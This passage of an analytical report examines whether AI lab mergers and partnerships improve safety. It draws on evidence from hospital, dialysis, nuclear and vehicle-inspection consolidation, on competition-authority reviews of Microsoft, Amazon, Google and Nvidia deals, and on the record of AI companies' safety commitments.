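Foreign rivals are the most important omission from the case for mergers. Gan considers only domestic labs, but a foreign lab could be the third rival in the example and take sales from any company that waited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equal players, with the United States and China as the intended example. A merger between two American labs would still leave two players in that race, and might give the American side more resources to compete.

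The race models also tend to treat a merger as only removing a competitor, which leaves out its effect on safeguards. A merged lab might replace two sets of safeguards with one, so a single flaw would affect all its customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that market concentration can create such single points of failure. If two labs use different safeguards, one set may still work when the other fails, though there are also two labs that could cause an accident.

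A monopolist that controlled the most capable AI could also gain power over governments and other companies that depended on it. None of these race models includes the harm from that power, and most include only the firms' own gains and losses. A monopoly can therefore look best in these models even if the public could no longer regulate it.

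## Measured effects of mergers on safety in other industries

Too few AI labs have merged to show whether the race models or the innovation models are more accurate. Health care offers better evidence because hundreds of hospitals have changed owners and all of them record patient deaths.

### Hospitals under new owners

*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 US hospitals bought by other hospitals or hospital groups between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 hospitals that kept their owners. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed over the same years. For example, if scores fell by 3 points at the acquired hospitals and by 1 point at the others, the estimated effect of the purchases would be a fall of 2 points. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by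 the same amount without the purchases.

Three years after a purchase, patients at acquired hospitals reported worse experiences, a decline equivalent to a hospital falling from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Death rates and readmissions within 30 days did not change significantly. The acquired hospitals also improved on measures of whether patients received particular treatments, but nearly all of that improvement came before the sale, so it can't be attributed to the new owners.

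The study's result for deaths is consistent with a modest increase or decrease. About 6.5% of patients died within 30 days of admission, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 20 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients to 14 more. Hospitals that claimed a merger would save 20 lives per 10,000 patients might be right, but they would need their own evidence.

Patients can judge how staff treat them far more easily than they can judge a hospital's death rate, so weaker competition might first damage the quality that patients can see. That would fit these results, but Beaulieu and colleagues could not confirm it, partly because they did not measure how closely the merging hospitals had competed. They found that the decline came largely from purchases by hospitals with poor scores, and that high-scoring buyers brought no matching improvement. This comparison was exploratory, but it is discouraging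 for a lab that expects to become safer by joining a more careful company.

In England, the government arranged hospital mergers. Of 223 general hospitals in 1997, 112 had merged by 2006. *Can governments do it better?* (Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper, 2012) compared 102 of the merged hospitals with similar hospitals that never merged, from two years before the government approved each merger to four years after. Closing a hospital is unpopular, so mergers were less common where a parliamentary seat was closely contested. This made the comparison more credible, because one hospital could merge and a similar one not for reasons unrelated to their care.

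After merging, the hospitals had 11–12% fewer admissions, staff and beds. They treated no more patients per employee, their waiting times rose, and by the fourth year their deficits had grown to nearly £3 million. Stroke patients were more likely to die or be readmitted, although the hospitals were not admitting sicker patients. Outcomes for patients with heart attacks and broken hips hardly changed.

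The study's main weakness is that it can't separate the effect of losing beds from the effect of losing a competitor, because these mergers were partly meant to remove spare capacity. Gaynor and colleagues also examined many outcomes, so one or two bad results could be chance. Their findings are compatible with the CMA's later decision in Manchester, where the hospitals had shown specific gains for specific services, because a few mergers can work well even if the average result is poor.

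Some hospital mergers seem to have saved lives. Jiang, Fingar and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals*, compared 172 merged rural hospitals in the US with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration* describes a community hospital with limited resources that joined a university hospital system. Its death rate fell by 0.71 percentage points, or 27%, though this is evidence from only one hospital.

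By merging, a small or poor hospital may gain specialists and equipment that it could not afford alone. A frontier lab that can raise billions of dollars has much less to gain in this way. The research is also less settled than one might expect from the number of studies. In *Impact of hospital mergers*, Mariani, Sisti and colleagues (2022) still described the literature on mergers and health care quality as lacking.

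### Dialysis clinics that copied their buyers

Dialysis machines filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Between 1998 and 2010, large chains bought more than 1,200 independent dialysis clinics in the US. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2019) compared the treatment of similar patients at the same clinic before and after its sale.

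After the sale, patients were 4.2% more likely to go into hospital in a given month. This is a relative change, so a monthly rate of 10% would rise to about 10.4%. The survival rate of new patients fell by between 1.3% and 2.9%, depending on how long the researchers followed them. New patients were also 8.5% less likely to receive a kidney transplant or join the waiting list in their first year. One measure clearly improved, with patients 1.8% more likely to have enough waste removed from their blood.

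After the acquisitions, the chains replaced skilled nurses with less-skilled technicians, and each employee looked after 11.7% more patients. Doses of Epogen, an anaemia drug, rose by 129%. Medicare, the public insurer, paid clinics for each unit of the drug, and the chains could buy it at a discount. Excessive doses raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Medicare paid 6.9% more per treatment, although the care was worse.

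Market power does not explain the decline, because the results were similar whether or not a purchase made the local market more concentrated. Patients rarely change clinics, mainly because of the travel involved, so clinics already had little reason to compete on quality. Eliason and colleagues concluded that care got worse because the clinics adopted their buyers' methods.

Reviewers who looked only for lost competition would miss this kind of harm. If a cloud provider with no models of its own bought a lab, the number of competing labs would stay the same, but the provider could still impose its own staffing and release schedule. Whether that made the lab safer would depend on the provider's practices and how it made money.

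The chains did not choose clinics at random, although comparing each clinic with its own past controls for many of the differences between clinics. The drug payments are a bigger obstacle to generalising. Medicare stopped paying separately for these drugs in 2011, so even dialysis chains no longer have the same incentive.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with those that price-regulated utilities kept and found that safety improved after the sales. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

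In a summary published by the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reported fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, and fewer serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors. Workers also received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

The sales also concentrated the industry. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* reports that the three largest companies came to control more than a third of US nuclear capacity. The reactors got new owners and lost their regulated prices at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of consolidation or prove that it makes dangerous industries safer.

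Hausman's own explanation is based on competition. A running reactor earned large profits in the new markets, and the safety regulator could shut down a plant it considered unsafe, so an owner who neglected maintenance risked losing a lot of money. The old utilities had less to lose because regulators set their prices to cover their costs. If this is right, commercial pressure can be compatible with safety, which weakens the case for merging to reduce race pressure. It also means the result might not hold under a weaker regulator, as Hausman acknowledged.

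The improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in the same journal. The evidence therefore gives more reason to doubt that safety collapsed, as some had feared, than to conclude that it improved.

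Other evidence also suggests that the regulator matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took 1% longer to review went on to have about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month. The finding held after many statistical controls, but reactors with long reviews may still have differed from the others in ways the data do not show.

None of these studies could measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman had to assume that fires and malfunctions become more common as the risk of disaster rises. An AI authority would have to make a similar assumption if it used small incidents to judge catastrophic risk, and that link is even less certain for AI.

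### Inspectors who became lenient to keep customers

Vehicle inspection provides the best evidence that competition can make companies less careful. In New York State, private garages carry out mandatory emissions tests at a price set by the state. Because the garages can't compete on price, passing cars is one of the few ways they can attract customers. Drivers are happy with lenient inspections even though people nearby breathe the exhaust.

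*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, allowing for each car's age, model and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and newly opened garages responded more strongly than established ones. Garages had a clear motive to pass cars, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

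The study infers leniency from pass rates, not from direct observation of cheating. It also compares neighbourhoods, so it doesn't show what happened when two garages merged. But several details support the explanation. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby. Competition also had little effect on pass rates for cars built from 2001 onwards, which were subject to stricter testing rules that made faults harder to hide.

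AI safety testing can create the same conflict. Suppose a lab pays an outside firm to test a new model for dangerous abilities. If the firm wants another month, the lab can look for a quicker firm, just as drivers can go "audit shopping". The public would prefer the stricter firm but doesn't pay for the test. Labs that test their own models face similar pressure when customers want earlier releases or fewer refusals.

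The garage study supports the race-pressure argument, but it doesn't show that labs should merge. The results for newer cars suggest that harder-to-manipulate tests can remove most of the pressure without reducing the number of competitors. And if the problem is that testing firms compete to be lenient, a merger between two labs wouldn't reduce that competition.

Evidence from carmakers is mixed. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions. Volkswagen had installed devices that could detect a laboratory test and change how the car ran. But companies that stop competing may also agree to be less careful. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, which left more boot space but increased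 pollution.

### Whether promised efficiencies arrive

Research on mergers in general gives little support to companies' efficiency claims. In its 2026 guidance, the CMA acknowledged that mergers between competitors can produce efficiencies that benefit customers. But it said that in many cases, particularly in concentrated markets, these efficiencies do not appear or are too small to make up for the lost competition. It cited a 2015 book on US mergers by Kwoka, Greenfield and Gu and a 2016 review of EU merger decisions by Ormosi and colleagues.

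A deal between a cloud provider and a lab is often partly vertical, meaning it joins companies at different stages of a supply chain. The CMA described the evidence on vertical mergers as more limited and mixed, citing a 2021 review by Beck and Scott Morton. An authority therefore has less reason to expect that a vertical deal's efficiencies won't occur, but still no good reason to assume they will.

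In September 2026, the European Commission published a much larger study by Barbini and Renié, covering almost 4,000 mergers that it had cleared since 1990. They found that patents, weighted by how often they were cited, fell by around 18% over the five years after a merger, while markups and profits rose by about 3–5%. Patents also fell at competing companies, whereas in Motta and Tarantino's model competitors innovate more after a merger.

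Patents are a poor measure of AI safety work because a lab may publish a method for controlling its models, or keep it secret, without patenting it. A fall in patents across an industry could also have causes other than the merger. Still, if the Commission's average is roughly right, a lab that says a merger will increase its research is predicting an unusual result and should explain why its deal would be different.

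### How far the results apply to AI

These studies give an authority no basis for presuming that a merger will improve safety. The broadest study of American hospitals found no clear gain, the English mergers brought little benefit to patients, and the dialysis purchases did harm. But the rural hospitals show that improvements are possible, so an authority shouldn't presume that a safety claim is false either. The authority would learn more from how the buyer runs its existing business and what happened at companies it bought before than from these averages.

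The differences between the studies depend partly on who can see a safety problem and who can punish it. Customers can judge an AI product's reliability for themselves, so the closest comparison is patient experience, which got worse after mergers. Protection against misuse is closer to vehicle inspection, at least where customers want fewer refusals. In that case, competition may reduce safety unless somebody else checks the safeguards. The nuclear studies are the closest match for catastrophic risk, but they measured fires and shutdowns under a regulator that could close a plant. This is a plausible reading of a few very different studies, none of which tested it directly.

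It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to AI. A hospital merger affects one area, so researchers can compare the merged hospitals with thousands of others. A merger between two frontier labs could change the whole industry at once, leaving no unaffected labs for comparison. An AI lab might also replace its models several times during a three-year study, whereas hospitals treat the same illnesses year after year.

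Catastrophes are the hardest outcome to study because even a large change in the risk would go undetected for years. If a merger halved the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would rise from about 90% to 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost as likely if the merger had done nothing.

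## What authorities decided about AI investments, partnerships and acquisitions

Between December 2023 and March 2025, the CMA reviewed five deals between large technology companies and AI developers. It never had to decide whether any of them would make AI safer, because it lacked jurisdiction over four and found no harm in the fifth that a benefit would need to offset.

The companies may never have claimed safety as a benefit of their deals. The CMA's published decisions on OpenAI, Inflection and Amazon's stake in Anthropic mention safety only as part of a company's work or as a measure of a product's quality. But the CMA removed confidential passages from all three decisions, including most of Microsoft's reasons for the Inflection deal, so the companies could have made a safety claim that the public can't see.

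### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). For years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing. It also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

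British merger law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence, de facto control (the ability to determine a company's policy) and a controlling interest. A move to a higher level counts as a new merger. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA has only about four months to act once a completed deal is public. The CMA had seen no reason to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. It also took no action when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, because it thought Microsoft's influence had not changed. By the end of that year, the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since moved to a higher level of control.

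The events of November 2023 suggested that it might have. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it. Microsoft hired Altman two days later and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to leave. Within days OpenAI reinstated Altman and replaced most of the board.

The CMA opened its inquiry the following month. It feared that Microsoft could use any control over OpenAI to keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers and software makers. It was also concerned about the markets for AI computing, where OpenAI was a potentially important customer, and for models and chatbots, which both companies supplied.

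After 15 months, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. OpenAI had since raised money from other investors. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could buy new computing elsewhere if Microsoft did not supply it, except for the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models. The CMA gave this change particular weight, although the companies had not committed to the CMA to keep it and could renegotiate it. The CMA also stressed that its decision was not a finding that the partnership was harmless.

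The companies referred to safety only once in their arguments, when OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. If OpenAI later claimed that closer ties with Microsoft would improve its safety work, an authority could cite this statement against the claim. OpenAI could reply that Microsoft's chips increase its total resources, but it would then have to show that safety work gets a share of the increase.

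OpenAI's account of the relationship also changed during the inquiry. It first said Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. In September 2024 it told the CMA about Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The details are confidential. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring, and it said Microsoft had an incentive to use that process to gain influence. An authority that had relied on OpenAI's first account would have been misled, which is a good reason to check safety claims against internal documents, as the CMA did here.

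Altman's return also raises a safety question that the CMA had no reason to consider. OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and a commercial partner helped to reverse the board's decision to remove Altman. The CMA examined what this showed about control over OpenAI's commercial policy, not whether it weakened the board as a check on the company. A partner's influence could make a lab more careful, but it could also help the lab's managers resist people who want more caution.

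German and EU authorities also did not carry out a full merger review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In November 2023 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded that Microsoft had probably acquired enough influence over OpenAI for merger control to apply in principle, but that it did not apply because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the relevant time. A later increase in Microsoft's influence could still require a review. EU regulators saw no need for a formal merger investigation because the partnership was not a takeover, according to Fortune (2024).

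### Smaller stakes in Mistral and Anthropic

Microsoft's deal with Mistral, a French AI developer, was far smaller. Microsoft invested about €15 million, supplied computing power and sold Mistral's models through its cloud. Fortune reported that the CMA closed the case in May 2024 because Microsoft could not materially influence Mistral's commercial policy.

In November 2024 the CMA reached the same conclusion about Google's partnership with Anthropic. Joel Bamford, its executive director of mergers, said this was because Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, according to Computer Weekly. Anthropic's British turnover was also below the £70 million threshold that then applied, the East Anglian Daily Times reported.

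Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside UK merger review solely because it did not meet the jurisdictional thresholds. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a $4 billion investment that could convert into non-voting shares. Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider for certain workloads, and Anthropic agreed to offer its models through Amazon's cloud. None of these arrangements was exclusive, but Amazon gained the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

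The CMA considered whether these terms together amounted to material influence, noting that computing and distribution contracts can create such influence if a developer comes to depend on them. It never had to decide, because it also needed either British turnover above £70 million or a combined share of at least 25% in the supply of some product. It tried several product definitions and ways of measuring the share, but the share was always below 25%.

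The same deal might go further in the review process today. Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to review a merger if one company has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has some connection with the UK. A large cloud provider could meet the first two requirements by itself, even if the lab sold very little in the UK. The CMA would still have to show that the provider had gained at least material influence over the lab.

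CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, defended Amazon's investment in Anthropic. It told the CMA that Amazon was taking only a minority stake, that Anthropic would remain a separate company and that the deal contained no exclusivity commitment. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organisation, took the opposite side in a submission on AI partnerships. It urged the CMA to act early, because undoing a monopoly such as Google's in search is difficult and expensive.

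A company that argues its partner lab is independent limits the safety benefits it can plausibly claim from the partnership. A provider that can't influence a lab's policy can still supply chips or protect the lab's model weights, but it can hardly promise that the lab will adopt better testing methods or delay a release, because those decisions belong to the lab. To get credit for such changes, the company would have to explain how the partnership would bring them about, and that explanation might give the authority evidence that the company influences the lab.

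### The hiring of Inflection's staff

Inflection, an American start-up, made a chatbot called Pi, which it promoted as emotionally intelligent. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders. Microsoft also paid Inflection for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and for a waiver of any claims over the hiring. Inflection stayed in business and still owned Pi.

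Microsoft argued that this was not a merger. It said that people had resigned from one company and accepted jobs at another, as they do in any free labour market, and that no minimum number had to accept. The law distinguishes between buying a business and buying "bare assets" such as equipment or individual workers' labour.

The CMA rejected this argument in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately. Microsoft had acquired an established team, with shared projects and know-how, that could immediately continue Inflection's work on consumer AI. Because AI products quickly become obsolete without the people who develop them, the CMA considered that a team alone could count as a business, and the licence strengthened the case that this one did.

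The CMA still had to meet the 25% test. It measured shares of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, and counted OpenAI's ChatGPT towards Microsoft's share because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Together the companies had between 60% and 70% of visits. Microsoft's own Copilot and Inflection's Pi had at most 5% each, so the deal would have been far below the threshold without ChatGPT. The CMA could therefore review this deal only because of an earlier partnership, which it could no longer review separately.

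The CMA then looked for harm in two markets, consumer chatbots and the models behind them. Pi ranked tenth among 14 chatbots and was not gaining share. Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals in its internal documents but rarely mentioned Inflection. Potential business customers saw nothing distinctive in Inflection's models. The CMA found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, so it did not need to consider "countervailing factors", which is where efficiencies would have come up.

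If a later case reached that stage, two details of this decision would support treating reliability as a form of quality. The CMA listed safety among the measures people can use to compare AI models, alongside speed and efficient use of computing. At least one competitor also named safety as a factor in developing its products.

The CMA gave little weight to Inflection's abilities in emotional intelligence as a competitive strength. Inflection believed that it led the field in this quality and had invested heavily in it, but nobody had an objective way to measure it. Most competitors offered no view on Inflection's abilities, and Microsoft's documents did not suggest that those abilities put Microsoft under pressure. Authorities could respond the same way to a lab that says it has the best safety culture.

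Microsoft also told the CMA that buying Inflection outright would not have produced "any material synergies". It said this to explain the structure of the deal, but a company that argues this would struggle to claim later that a full merger was necessary for safety.

The Bundeskartellamt and the European Commission also considered the licence-and-hire deal a merger. The Bundeskartellamt reported in November 2024 that Inflection had too little business in Germany for a review. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to investigate, but they withdrew their requests after the ruling in the Grail case limited such referrals. Only the CMA could therefore examine the deal's effects.

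### What the FTC found in the contracts

American officials studied the partnerships without ruling on them. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their deals. A year later, the FTC (2025) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

The cloud providers held equity in the labs and, in some cases, rights to a share of their revenue. They also had various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to deal exclusively with the lab. The labs had agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The partners shared computing, technical information and other resources.

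Suppose a provider invests $4 billion in a lab on condition that the lab spends $3 billion of it on the provider's cloud. The lab gains a lot of computing power but can spend only $1 billion elsewhere. The commitment shows that the lab will use the provider's chips, but doesn't guarantee its safety researchers access to them.

The staff identified three ways the partnerships could harm competition. They could reduce other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers. They could make it harder for a lab to change providers, because of its contracts and the technical work it would have to redo. And they could give the provider sensitive information about the lab's technology and business that the provider's competitors could not get.

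The last of these harms could come with one of the most plausible safety benefits, better security. A provider that protects a lab's model weights may need to know in detail how the lab stores and runs its models, and that knowledge is commercially valuable if the provider also develops rival models. An authority that credited better security would therefore want to know whether the provider's security staff could work without passing information to its model developers. The FTC required a similar separation of confidential information in the rocket venture.

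The staff report did not decide whether any of the partnerships was lawful. The companies had to answer questions about their contracts but did not have to prove that the contracts produced benefits.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google's investment in Anthropic came up again in a US antitrust case about search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The DOJ then proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, including Anthropic.

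Anthropic objected in February 2025. It argued that a forced sale could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money, which would make it less able to develop new products and compete. The DOJ dropped the proposal in March, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Anthropic opposed this too, because it expected the requirement to discourage Google from investing in smaller AI companies.

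When Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025, Google kept its stake. He restricted Google's exclusive distribution contracts and extended those restrictions to its AI app, Gemini, because he worried that Google could repeat in AI what it had done in search.

This was a case about past conduct, not a merger review, but Anthropic's argument has the form of an efficiency claim. Anthropic argued that the investment funded a competitor to Google, and that ending the link would destroy this benefit. A safety claim could be made in the same way if the money also paid for safety research that Anthropic would otherwise have to cut. It would need evidence about Anthropic's research budget and about whether other investors would have replaced the money on similar terms.

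### Why the reviews stopped before benefits

Vaithyanathan's finding that authorities had placed most large AI partnerships outside merger law fits this record. The European reviews of the five deals ended as follows:

| Deal | Authority | Why the review ended |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/OpenAI | CMA | Microsoft's influence had not become control |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | Bundeskartellamt | Too little German business at the relevant time |
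| Microsoft/OpenAI | European Commission | Partnership fell short of a takeover |
| Microsoft/Mistral | CMA | No material influence |
| Amazon/Anthropic | CMA | Turnover and share of supply too low |
| Alphabet/Anthropic | CMA | No material influence |
| Microsoft/Inflection | CMA | A merger, but no harm found |
| Microsoft/Inflection | Bundeskartellamt | A merger, but too little German business |
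| Microsoft/Inflection | European Commission | A merger, but no remaining request to review it |

No authority got as far as weighing benefits against harm in these cases, so none accepted or rejected safety benefits. Decisions about hospitals and cancer tests are much stronger evidence of how an authority would treat a safety claim, because there the authorities examined the claims themselves.

Companies also have a tactical reason to say little about benefits. If they can end a review by showing too little influence or turnover, they gain nothing by starting a debate about safety in which they bear the burden of proof. An efficiency claim might even suggest that they expect the authority to find harm.

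In the OpenAI case, the CMA described the benefits of AI partnerships in general terms, saying they could give developers access to scarce inputs and help them bring models to market "faster and on a broader basis". This is clearly a benefit for competition. People who worry about race pressure might see the same speed as a drawback, but the CMA did not have to choose between these views.

Wider jurisdiction would bring more partnerships under review, but it would not by itself lead authorities to test more safety claims, because they would still consider benefits only in deals that appeared to harm competition. That is reasonable for merger law, since a deal that does not harm competition needs no justification under it.

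### Nvidia's purchases

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has been buying companies outright, so regulators don't have to decide whether it has influence over them. These deals can still be too small for review. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers divide work among AI chips. The deal fell below the EU's thresholds, but Italy, which had the power under national law to call in smaller deals, referred it to the European Commission.

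The Commission examined whether Nvidia, after buying Run:ai, could make its chips work less well with rival software. It cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024 because customers had credible alternatives and Run:ai was not an important supplier. Nvidia still asked the EU's General Court to annul the referral that had brought the deal to the Commission, arguing among other things that such referrals deprive companies of legal certainty. The case is pending. If Nvidia wins, more purchases of young AI companies with little revenue could escape EU review. If it loses, countries with call-in powers will have a way around the limits set in the Grail case.

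Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, is much larger. 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, put the price at $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion in shares to retain staff. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and over 18 million developers use it. The DOJ is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. By 29 October 2026, the DOJ had neither challenged the deal nor made a public "second request", a formal demand for more evidence, which prolongs a merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

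*Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review runs alongside a broader, years-long investigation of Nvidia. The questions extend to Nvidia's investments and sales tactics, according to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a summary of Reuters reporting. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials have also looked at the Run:ai purchase and a deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and recruited its engineers. They want to know whether Nvidia offered customers larger supplies of its chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors.

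Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open and continue to work with other chip and cloud companies. The promise may address the DOJ's concern, but it is not an efficiency, because Hugging Face already does these things. It would only prevent a harm that the deal makes possible. The same would be true if a cloud provider bought a lab and promised to keep the lab's safety team.

To claim a safety benefit, Nvidia would need to offer an improvement, such as better detection of malicious code in downloaded models. Users could see its value, and outsiders could test it with a set of infected files. Nvidia would then have to explain why Hugging Face couldn't buy the same protection from a security company. A claim that the deal would slow the AI race would probably be even less welcome than usual. A DOJ spokesperson declined to discuss the inquiry but said the department would continue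 to prioritize advancing superintelligence for the benefit of Americans.

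## How far AI companies' safety claims can be trusted and measured

No authority has yet had to decide whether to believe a safety claim about an AI deal. An authority facing that decision could check whether AI companies kept their earlier promises and whether anyone can measure the safety improvement they now promise.

An authority reviewing a deal would need to watch for safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary products, capabilities or commercial aims as safety improvements. Suppose a lab trains a larger model that makes fewer factual mistakes, and tells the authority that the lab's safety research is working. The reduction in mistakes is real, but the larger model would probably have made fewer of them without any safety research.

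### Promises that came with deals

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, and Google agreed. Google never published the board's membership, and by most later accounts the board met only once, in 2015. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

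The founders also obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes or surveillance. Google made a similar pledge about weapons and surveillance in its public AI principles of 2018, but removed it in February 2025.

DeepMind kept a large safety research team after Google bought it and set up internal committees to review its work, but those committees answer to the company's managers. The ethics board is probably the closest precedent for a safety commitment in an AI acquisition. Because Google and DeepMind's founders had agreed on it privately, outsiders could not check whether it existed in any useful sense.

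Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint deployment safety board that had to approve any release by either company of a model above a certain capability level. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times about this in 2024, and Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features, when it had approved only one.

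This board reviewed models, unlike DeepMind's, which barely functioned. It failed when one partner wanted to move quickly, which is when a safety board is useful. An authority reviewing a new deal with a similar board would want to know who can release a model without the board's approval, and how anyone would find out.

### OpenAI's computing pledge and its charter

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused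 its requests for chips. OpenAI published no figures at the time showing how much computing power the team had received.

The wording of the pledge would have made it hard to enforce anyway. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, not of what it would have later. If a lab pledges 20% when it has 100 units of computing power, it owes its safety team 20 units, which is only 2% of the total if the lab has 1,000 units three years later. The announcement also didn't say whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. A cloud provider's promise to give a lab's safety team "20% of our chips" would have the same problems unless it stated the date, the total and the schedule.

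In its 2018 charter, OpenAI addressed race pressure by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI is not known to have acted on this clause, but it is hard to say that it has broken it, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to success. It can always conclude that no rival qualifies. An authority should assume that a merged company's promise to slow down "if the risks become too high" has the same weakness, unless someone else judges the risks.

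### Promises that companies kept

Some promises did lead to action. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. This promise was easy to check because it was about a specific action that outsiders could see.

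Anthropic has also published risk reports regularly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations under the company's own safety policy and released it with an independent review by METR. Fuller reports followed in February and August 2026.

But a company can also avoid breaking a safety commitment by changing it. Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, listed actions by Anthropic that he found hard to reconcile with its stated aims. In the third version of its safety policy, for example, Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He replied with a list of steps that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including strict filters against biological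 misuse, a delay to its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these steps had led to such losses, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them.

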